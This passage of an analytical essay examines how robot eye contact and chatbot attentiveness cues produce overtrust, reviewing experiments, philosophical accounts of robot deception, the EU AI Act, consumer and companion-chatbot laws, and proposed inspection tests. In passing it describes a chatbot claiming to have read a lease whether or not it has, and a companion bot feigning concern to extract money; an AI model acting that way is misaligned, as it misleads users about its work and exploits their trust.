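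But the children heard these statements along with many others about feelings and thoughts, so it is unclear which ones lowered their trust. The robot's face tracking was also on, and the experimenter did not explain what its gaze meant. A child who saw the robot's head follow her might reasonably have suspected that it did know she was there. A hidden operator was controlling the robot, so a person, though not the robot, was paying attention to the children.

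The questionnaire measured whether the children thought the robot was honest and trustworthy and could keep a secret, not whether they thought its answers were right. The experiment therefore does not show that they would have been less likely to follow bad advice.

Van Straten and colleagues had the experimenter give the explanations partly because a robot that describes its own limits, for example by telling someone it doesn't know they are there, may seem self-aware. In a later experiment with 276 children, *Transparent robots* (2023), the robot did describe its own limits, and trust and closeness fell. Yet in another experiment by van Straten, Peter and Kühne, with 168 children, neither the robot's description of itself nor the sight of the person controlling it changed trust or closeness. Since the results conflict, it is uncertain whether such honesty reduces engagement. Van Straten's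 hopeful conclusion, quoted by the University of Amsterdam (2021), is that children may see a robot as a potential friend whatever they know about its limitations, so designers may not need to deceive them to get the benefits.

A proper test would be simple to run at a bench with three groups. One would read nothing, one would read that the robot can make mistakes, and one would read what the robot's eyes do and do not show. An eye tracker would then record how often each group looked at the arm. The statement about the eyes might not change where people look, even if everyone believed it, because people tend to follow gaze by habit. A demonstration in which the eyes stay on the worker while someone covers the arm's camera might be more memorable than a written statement.

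### Making people decide first

Other remedies leave the machine unchanged and change what the person has to do. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such measures on people choosing healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before they saw its advice, some had to wait for the advice, and some saw it only if they asked. Taken together, the measures made people less likely to accept wrong advice than when they saw the advice and an explanation straight away. The measures act on step 4 because they make people do some checking regardless of what they think of the machine.

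People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more from the designs, which may therefore be least helpful to those most inclined to accept whatever the machine recommends.

Having people decide before they hear a machine's advice is not enough to prevent unwarranted trust. In Holbrook and colleagues' study, students answered before they heard from the drone adviser, but still often changed their answers when it disagreed. People who have committed to an answer may look at the advice more critically, but they can still abandon their answer when they are unsure.

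The method also suits advice better than physical work. The tenant could write down what she thinks the break clause means before she asks the chatbot, but the worker at the bench has no answer to write down. Her employer could make her press a button to confirm that she has looked at the arm, but this would slow every reach, and she would soon learn to press it without looking.

### Aiming for enough trust

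Much research on trust in robots is about restoring it after a mistake. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, propose aiming for trust that is good enough for the task, which they call satisficing. The amount of trust needed changes during a mission. A slow rover mapping an empty building may need little, while an unreliable drone flying near civilians may need more than people should give it.

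In one framework, the team agrees beforehand when a robot should hand over control. During the mission, software estimates people's trust in the robot from signs such as where they look, how closely they work with it and how often they override it. If trust is too low for the task, the robot can apologise, explain itself or move closer. If trust is too high, it can warn people of its limits. The team can also give the robot less autonomy, so that the task requires less trust.

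That last option is the most useful for the bench because it doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs. If the arm slowed down whenever it had no data on the worker's hand, she would be safer even if she kept misreading the eyes. However, the work would be slower, or the people who take over would have more to do.

The framework also has a weakness, because the trust a task requires is not the same as the trust a robot deserves. Webb and Hunt suggest that staying close to people and moving in step with them could help to rebuild trust. A robot that did this whenever its estimate of someone's trust fell would be using attentiveness to raise trust without becoming more reliable. They also allow for reducing trust when a robot is poorly suited to its task, but this safeguard works only if the software has accurate information about both the robot's capability and people's trust in it.

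Nobody has tested the whole framework. An earlier experiment with 22 people found that changes in trust correlated with how closely a person's movements matched those of the robot they used most, but it did not show that software could estimate trust well enough to act on it.

### How the evidence compares

Some remedies have evidence about behaviour, while others have only ratings, guesses or arguments:

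| Remedy | Best evidence so far | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the cue | Comparisons in which people followed wrong advice, with mixed results | Slower coordination if the cue was informative |
| Tie it to processing | Tests of accurate eyes, without an empty version for comparison | Less eye contact, and more harm when it fails |
| Show the field of view | Guesses by 41 people | Equipment and a few seconds |
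| Warn of a likely failure | Two experiments that recorded how people stepped in | Interruptions, and false reassurance between warnings |
| "This is a machine" | A large experiment that found no effect on persuasion | Possible distress for isolated users |
| "This machine can be wrong" | No comparison with an unwarned group | Little |
| "This gesture does not mean it is attending" | No separate test | Possibly less closeness |
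| Decide before advice | An experiment with wrong advice | Effort, and designs that people dislike |
| Aim for enough trust | A framework | More work for people |

Warning gestures and deciding first have the best support, because in both cases experimenters made the machine fail and recorded what people did. But neither was designed to counter an attentive manner. A robot that gazed warmly at people while signalling that it was unsure might weaken its own warning, and nobody seems to have tested this combination.

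The disclosure that best fits the problem has the weakest evidence behind it. Designers who use it can at least combine it with a change to the machine, such as a robot arm that slows down when it loses track of a hand, so that a worker's safety doesn't depend on remembering the notice.

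## Deception, law and standards

A manufacturer may leave a misleading cue in place even when it would be cheap to fix, because the cue helps sell the machine. Regulators have a stronger case for intervening if the cue deceives people, but philosophers and roboticists disagree about what counts as deception.

### Honest and dishonest anthropomorphism

In *Averting Robot Eyes*, Kaminski, Rueben and colleagues (2017) proposed five design principles to protect people's privacy around home robots. One of them, honest anthropomorphism, is that a machine's humanlike features should not mislead people about what it senses or does. In one of their examples, which Danaher (2020) recounts in *Robot Betrayal*, a robot seems to look away from someone while a concealed camera keeps recording her.

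The bench robot's eyes suggest that its arm is attentive when it is not. The home robot has the opposite fault, because its eyes hide the fact that its camera is watching. Both robots mislead people because people expect a robot to see where its eyes point, as a person does.

Brenda Leong and Evan Selinger call violations of the principle "dishonest anthropomorphism". Their paper *Robot Eyes Wide Shut* (2019) classifies its basic types and the harms each can cause, so that engineers and regulators can protect consumers. In Danaher's summary of their view, humanlike features trigger expectations automatically, and a robot can then exploit abilities that no human has, such as infrared vision. Leong and Selinger want robots to signal clearly what they are doing and how they differ from people.

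### What makes a false cue deceptive

According to Danaher, a robot deceives when it gives a signal that violates the expectations people normally attach to that signal, and this serves an ulterior end of the robot or of someone else, such as its manufacturer.

He adapts this from Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell, who point out that a statement can deceive without being false. One of their examples is paltering, or distracting someone with an irrelevant truth. The bench robot's eye contact is similar, because the head really has found the worker's face, but that has no bearing on whether the arm will stop. A chatbot that says it has read a lease regardless of whether it has is closer to what they call bullshitting, which is speaking with reckless disregard for the truth.

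Of Danaher's conditions for deception, the ulterior end is the hardest to establish for the arm at the bench. If the manufacturer added the eyes because buyers prefer a robot that seems alert, it profits from the false impression. If an engineer simply reused a face detector from a toy, perhaps nobody profits from it. In that case there would be no deception on Danaher's account, even though the worker would be just as wrong about the arm.

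Danaher also separates three kinds of deception by what the signal is about:

- **External state deception** concerns the world outside the robot. A diagnostic robot might exaggerate an illness to sell treatment.
- **Superficial state deception** suggests an ability or inner state that the robot lacks.
- **Hidden state deception** conceals an ability or inner state that the robot has.

The averted eyes are the third kind, and the bench robot's eye contact looks like the second. But Danaher argues that the second kind is usually not deception. He reasons that people can judge one another's feelings only by behaviour, and that evidence about biology or brains does not override it. Some people lack much of the usual brain tissue but behave normally, and nobody concludes that their feelings are fake. He concludes that if a robot consistently behaves as though it cares about someone, that person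 is justified in treating the care as real. He calls this position ethical behaviourism.

It does not commit him to believing every cue. He says painted eyes should not convince anyone that a robot can see. A person should check whether its gaze follows her around the room, whether it can describe her clothes, and whether its other behaviour fits. The bench robot would pass the gaze check because its face detector follows her. It would fail when the arm ignored her hand, but she might discover that only by getting hurt.

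Ethical behaviourism is also less persuasive about attention than about love. Behaviour may be the best available evidence of love, because nobody can detect love by inspecting a robot's insides. But an engineer can determine whether data about a hand reach the arm's controller, and that evidence should override how the robot's eyes look.

Danaher condemns hidden state deception most strongly because he thinks it can amount to betrayal. He borrows the philosopher Avishai Margalit's distinction between thin relations, such as a market exchange, and thick ones, such as friendship, which carry duties of loyalty. Secret recording of an owner by a companion robot betrays a thick relation. Danaher gives a robot barista as an example of a thin relation, and the worker's relation with the bench robot seems thin too. His special protections would therefore not cover her, even though she could suffer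 a worse injury than the companion robot's owner.

According to *RoboLeaks* (Esposito, Rossi and colleagues, 2025), Henrik Skaug Sætra objects to separating superficial from hidden states because people often infer hidden states from superficial cues. The worker does this when she takes the direction of the drawn eyes as evidence of where the working camera points. Sætra also describes partial deception, in which someone knows that a robot is a machine but still reacts to it subconsciously as if it were not. This fits the worker at the bench well, since she never doubted that she was beside a robot.

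### Intentions or effects

Sharkey and Sharkey (2020), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, argue that deception can occur even if nobody intends it or gains by it. They point to people with dementia who come to believe that a doll, made as a child's toy, is a real baby, and who try to feed it and give up their bed for it. They judge whether such a deception is wrong by its likely effects on individuals and society. For example, a robotic seal that calms a distressed patient may deceive her but still do more good than harm.

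Attentiveness cues in social robots raise two kinds of concern. People may become attached to a robot that cannot care about them, or they may overestimate what it understands and trust it with decisions it cannot make. For instance, a robot minding a child might not distinguish between the child using scissors for a craft project and the child about to put them into a toaster. Developers and sellers bear some responsibility for harm they should have foreseen, whatever they intended.

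Sætra (2021), in *Social robot deception and the culture of trust*, likewise judges robot deception by its effects on the recipient, and adds that such deception could eventually weaken the trust that human cooperation depends on. This loss of trust is harder to measure than an injury, and people may well learn to distrust robots without distrusting one another.

Verdicts on the bench robot differ between accounts. Danaher describes two accounts more lenient than the Sharkeys'. Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel judge a robot's emotional cues by whether the cues help people and robots coordinate, and Isaac and Bridewell accept deception that serves a greater good. The Sharkeys discuss Tom Sorell and Heather Draper, who count a robot as deceptive only if its designer intentionally makes people believe it is a real human or animal.

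| Account | Main test | Do the bench robot's eyes deceive? |
|---|---|---|
| Sorell and Draper | Intent to pass the robot off as a living being | No |
| Danaher | A misleading signal with an ulterior end | Only if someone benefits from the false impression |
| Damiano and Dumouchel | Value for coordination | Probably, if their test extends to gaze |
| Sharkey and Sharkey | A false belief, intended or not | Yes, if the worker thinks the arm has noticed her |

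The Sharkeys' test is practical for regulators because an investigator can ask workers what they believe and watch what they do, whereas a manufacturer's motives are hard to prove. The test's weakness is that anticipating harm requires evidence. The Sharkeys concede that some of their own predictions are speculative, since nobody could ethically leave babies with robots to test those predictions.

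### Which deceptions people condemn

Rosero and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, tested how the public perceives Danaher's three kinds of robot deception. They gave each of 498 people one short written story about a robot, set in medicine, a home or a shop. In the hidden state story, as ScienceBlog describes it, a cleaning robot secretly recorded video. In the superficial state story, a robot moving furniture falsely claimed to feel pain.

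People rated the secret recording as the most deceptive and approved of it least. They found the other two stories about equally deceptive, but they generally approved of the external state deception and not of the false claim of pain. Many justified the external state deception as a way to spare someone's feelings. Many people who read about the recording also blamed someone other than the robot, such as its owner or designer.

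The public therefore seems to share Danaher's view that hidden state deception is the worst type, but not his view that the superficial type is usually harmless. The evidence is limited because only one story tested each type, and each story had its own setting and purpose. People may have disliked secret filming in a home, whatever technique the robot used, and approved of a lie because it was kind. Neither robot story involved gaze. A better comparison would use one robot in one workplace and change only whether its eyes falsely signalled attention or inattention.

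Moral disapproval is also a poor guide to danger. People might be outraged by a robot that claims to feel pain but not mind a friendly glance from an industrial arm, although only the glance could lead someone to put her hand in the arm's path.

### Grading humanlike design

Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026), in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, offer designers a scale based on what a machine claims about itself:

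| Level | What the machine claims | When they think it is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing humanlike | Vacuum cleaners, delivery robots, drones |
| 1 | Humanlike features, while stating that it is a machine | Most uses |
| 2 | Goals and autonomy of its own, by implication | Where there is a strong reason, such as better learning |
| 3 | Emotions, desires or a lasting self | Rare cases, such as life-or-death situations |

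The scale requires designers to justify a humanlike feature instead of adding it by default. But it measures how much a machine resembles a person, not whether its cues are accurate. The bench robot could display "I am just a machine" under its eyes and be rated Level 1 even if its gaze misled people beside it. A robot that accurately said "I can see your hand, so I'll wait" might be rated Level 2.

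A regulator also has to decide who is responsible for a mistaken impression. Axelsson and Shevlin (2026), in *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction*, reserve "anthropomorphism" for the human qualities that users perceive in a robot and "anthropomimesis" for the humanlike features that developers build in, knowingly or not. A worker who thinks a faceless arm has paused because it noticed her is largely responsible for that impression, but if the arm has eyes that follow her face, the designer has invited it.

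Axelsson and Shevlin argue that a developer may be responsible even for slight features when its users are children or cognitively impaired people, who are more likely to misread them. They also acknowledge that current measures mix a robot's features with people's impressions of it. One database, for example, records whether a robot has eyelashes or a nose, but uses these features to predict how humanlike people will think it looks. An inspector can count features much more easily than measure impressions, but the impressions lead people to stop checking.

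### The EU AI Act

Three provisions of the European Union's AI Act might apply to attentiveness cues. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the Act's timetable and took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned certain manipulative systems since February 2025. The ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort a person's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must lead the person to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The ban can in principle apply to a robot's gaze, because it is not limited to words or to people who mistake the machine for a human.

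Most false cues would probably fall outside the rule. The provider need not intend the harm, but the technique has to be purposefully manipulative or deceptive, and a reused face detector hardly seems to qualify. A regulator would also have to show that the eyes changed the worker's decision. The experiments on robot gaze would be little help, since they have usually found that eye contact has small or inconsistent effects on what people do. A companion chatbot that feigned concern to extract money from lonely users would be a much easier case.

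Article 14 deals most directly with overtrust. High-risk systems must allow people to oversee them effectively and remain aware of automation bias. The Omnibus postponed these duties. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in certain regulated products. Whether a workplace robot belongs to the second group depends partly on how the Act interacts with machinery law.

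Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not mention eyes or voices, but a regulator could argue that people cannot oversee a robot arm effectively if its face constantly signals that all is well. A provider could answer that it had trained operators to be aware of automation bias, but vague warnings have not prevented overtrust in experiments. Article 14 also covers only high-risk systems, so it is unlikely to protect a tenant who asks a general chatbot about her lease.

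Article 50 requires providers to ensure that people know they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. It has applied since 2 August 2026. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that the Omnibus did not defer this duty. The Omnibus gave extra time, until 2 December 2026, for marking synthetic content from systems already on the market. Article 50 is nearly irrelevant to the bench robot because of the exception for obvious cases. Even where the duty applies, telling people that a system is an AI does not tell them whether its nod means anything.

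### Reading signals and displaying them

Hone (2026), in *Dances with Robots*, argues that the Act's limits on emotion recognition are misplaced. The Act restricts systems that infer emotions from people's biometric data, and bans them in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety purposes. But a system may detect a smile if it does not infer happiness from it. (Hone attributes this exclusion to Article 3(41), but it is in recital 18, part of the Act's explanatory introduction.) A robot could therefore learn which tone or glance makes people agree with it and avoid these restrictions, as long as it does not label emotions.

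Hone thinks the law should consider what a system uses a signal for. Turn-taking cues seem harmless if they only help a robot time its speech. Unconscious signals that predict how a negotiation will go are more worrying, because a robot could respond to them in ways that influence the outcome. A test based on emotional labels doesn't distinguish these uses.

The argument is mostly about what robots read from people, whereas attentiveness cues are what robots display. A robot does both when it adjusts its display to a person's response, as a system trained to maximise engagement might. Hone's criticism is also too broad if it means that such influence is unregulated, because Article 5 bans manipulation whether or not the system infers an emotion. The regulatory gap is influence that is too weak, or too hard to prove, to meet that article's requirements.

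The restriction could even hinder a remedy. Software that estimates a worker's trust from her gaze, as Webb and Hunt envisage, might count as inferring an emotion in a workplace. Its provider would then have to rely on the safety exception.

### Machinery, consumer and companion laws

The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, is more directly relevant to a robot arm working beside people than the AI Act is. Its ergonomic requirements apply to machinery with self-evolving behaviour that works with varying autonomy. Where relevant, such machinery must respond to people appropriately, including through gestures, facial expressions or body movement, and must communicate its planned actions in a way operators can understand. A gaze that falsely suggests the arm has noticed someone is arguably not an appropriate response. But a robot whose software does not learn or change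 might fall outside this requirement, and the regulation does not specify how accurately a robot's gaze must reflect what it has detected.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent, and a practice can mislead through appearance as well as words. Hartzog (2015) argued that a "light but steady" response by the FTC would protect buyers of consumer robots without stifling the industry. Grossman (2018) reports in *Block that metaphor* that, while Leong and Selinger's work was still a draft, someone at a privacy conference suggested focusing on abuse instead of dishonesty, because laws against unfair and deceptive practices already existed.

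Regulators can apply existing law without having to settle which humanlike features are honest. This works best when a company has made a specific claim, such as "our assistant reads every page you upload", which a regulator can check against the software. A nod is harder to assess, because the regulator would first have to establish what consumers take it to mean. The bench worker has less protection than the tenant, because the law mainly protects consumers and her employer bought the robot.

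California's companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026, requires a clear notice that a chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could mistake it for one. If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. The law covers systems that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship, and exempts ordinary customer-service bots. It would not apply to the bench robot, and it does not require a companion chatbot that says "I understand" to actually understand.

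China's internet regulator published draft rules on humanlike interactive AI in December 2025. The final version followed in April 2026 and was due to take effect in July. The draft covered services that simulate a human personality and interact with users emotionally. It required these services to tell users they were dealing with AI, and to remind them when they seemed too dependent and after two hours of continuous use. It also banned the use of misleading information or "emotional traps" to induce unreasonable decisions. That ban could apply to a chatbot that falsely shows concern, even if everyone knows it is a machine. But an industrial arm with eyes does not offer emotional interaction in any ordinary sense.

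### Voluntary standards

Standards can be more specific than laws, but manufacturers usually choose whether to follow them. The Sharkeys discuss the fourth principle of robotics from Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, under which designers should not deceive vulnerable users and should make it clear that a robot is a machine. Making that clear would not help a worker who already knows she is next to a machine.

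The 2016 edition of BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots, treats deception as an ethical hazard whether or not anyone intends it. It advises against deceptive behaviour as well as deceptive appearance, and against unnecessary humanlike features. This advice clearly covers nonverbal cues, even when people know they come from a machine. But the guide is not binding, and manufacturers can interpret "unnecessary" loosely, because a designer can always say that a robot's eyes make it more pleasant to work with.

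In 2018, *Ethics of Robotic Deception*, published in *Technology and Society*, criticized the lack of guidelines for researchers on robot deception and noted that an initiative of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) was considering the problem. IEEE 7001, from 2021, sets testable levels of transparency for autonomous systems. At the middle level for users, a person can ask the system why it has just done something. The bench robot could therefore explain on request that its eyes follow faces, but a worker who thinks she already understands the glance has no reason to ask. A later standard, IEEE 7014, covers systems that simulate empathy, so it is more relevant to a consoling chatbot than to a robot arm.

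None of these standards appears to set a limit on how far a cue may raise people's reliance on a machine. The rules that come closest to the bench compare as follows:

| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Could it reach a false glance from a known machine? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | In force | Yes, but only with a purposeful technique and significant harm |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Indirectly, in high-risk systems |
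| AI Act, Article 50 | In force | No |
| Machinery Regulation | Due to apply from January 2027 | Arguably, for some self-evolving machinery |
| FTC law on deception | In force | Yes, if it misleads consumers about something important |
| California's chatbot law | In force | No |
| BS 8611 | Voluntary | Yes |

### Requiring cues to be contingent

A regulator could close much of the gap by allowing only contingent cues, which a machine gives only when it has current data about the person. For the bench robot, the rule might forbid eye contact with anyone within the arm's reach unless the arm's controller has current data on that person's position. This would protect workers who never read a notice, and no one would have to prove the manufacturer's motives.

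A rule that attentiveness cues must be accurate would require someone to decide what each cue suggests. Engineers could agree more easily on what eye contact means at a workbench than on what "I understand" means. A strict rule would also spoil some harmless products, such as a toy dog that tilts its head at random. The rule could be limited to cases where people are likely to act on a cue in a way that could hurt them. Even then, an accurate glance from a robot would encourage people to rely on it without guaranteeing that the robot's arm could stop in time.

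Compliance is fairly easy to check by covering the arm's camera, as in the contingency test. Suppose the rule allowed false eye contact in at most 5% of the moments when the arm has no data on the person. If the inspector sampled 59 such moments independently and saw no eye contact in any of them, she could be 95% confident that the robot complied, because a robot at the limit would pass with probability

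0.95^59 ≈ 0.048

Showing that a robot meets a 1% limit would take 299 trials without a failure, which a test rig could run in an afternoon. Manufacturers could program a robot to recognise the rig, so inspectors would also need to see the robot's software or logs. A log of both where the robot's eyes pointed and what its controller was tracking would also help after an accident.

### Requiring disclosure

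A disclosure rule would cost manufacturers less. It would be useful to workers at the bench only if it required a specific statement, such as "the eyes follow your face, but the arm cannot see you", because they already know that the robot is a machine. Manufacturers could keep the design, and employers could decide whether the eyes are worth having.

The main objection is that no experiment has shown that this kind of notice changes where people look. Visitors may never see it, and regular users may forget it. The Sharkeys doubt that constant reminders that a robot is only a machine would prevent attachment, and fear the reminders would reduce the comfort that people in therapy get from robotic pets.

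To check whether a label works, an inspector could ask new users, after an hour's work with the robot arm, whether it can see them. If most still said yes, the manufacturer would have to change the label or the eyes. This would be a better check than confirming that the label exists, which tempts regulators because it takes only a minute.

### Testing for overtrust before sale

The Sharkeys would put the burden of proof on manufacturers, as drug regulation does. Sensitive uses, such as the care of babies or frail old people, would be prohibited until there was convincing evidence of benefit. They also suggest a quality mark for robots that pass a set of ethical checks, and describe a pilot scheme with eight principles, including safety, transparency and well-being.

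A test for overtrust would compare how often people miss the machine's errors with and without the cue. Because it measures the harm directly, it would detect problems that the other rules do not cover, such as an honest cue that people rely on too much. Harmless cues would pass the test.

Testing whether a cue makes people more likely to follow wrong advice is expensive, because detecting small effects requires large samples. If 65% of people follow wrong advice without the cue, a test with one decision per person needs about 70 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 85%. To detect a rise to 70%, it needs nearly 1,400 in each group. Large companies could afford this, but a small robotics firm probably could not. A software update could also change the machine's manner a week after it passed the test.

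A public laboratory could spread the cost of testing by studying common cues once, such as face-tracking eyes on an industrial arm, and publishing the results for every manufacturer to use. Regulators would still have to decide how much added reliance is too much. An increase of five points might be acceptable for a restaurant recommendation but not for a dose of medicine. To verify a company's own tests, regulators could require it to register the plan in advance and hand over the raw data, then repeat a sample of the tests.

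### Limits in safety-critical work

The bluntest option is to ban attentiveness cues on machines that can injure people, unless the cue helps people work safely. The ban is easiest to justify where the eyes are purely decorative. On the virtual Baxter, eyes barely raised trust and slightly slowed people down, so a factory would lose little by removing them. An inspector could also see whether a robot arm had a face without having to test how the face affected people.

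A ban on all robot eyes would be too broad, because the eyes on the Sawyer robot helped people predict where its arm would go. The ban would need an exception for cues that depend on the machine's next action, and manufacturers would have to prove that their cues meet that condition. Safety-critical work is also hard to define. An arm that can crush a hand clearly qualifies, but a chatbot that usually suggests recipes becomes safety-critical when someone asks it about mixing two medicines.

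Regulators could instead leave the cues alone and require protection that works whatever people believe. An arm that slows down when it has no data on a nearby hand would meet such a rule, and an inspector could check this by moving a dummy hand into the arm's path while the eyes pointed straight at her. The rule would prevent the injury even if the eyes still misled people about what the arm detects. It has no obvious equivalent for the tenant, because a chatbot can't stop her from acting on a wrong date once she has read it.
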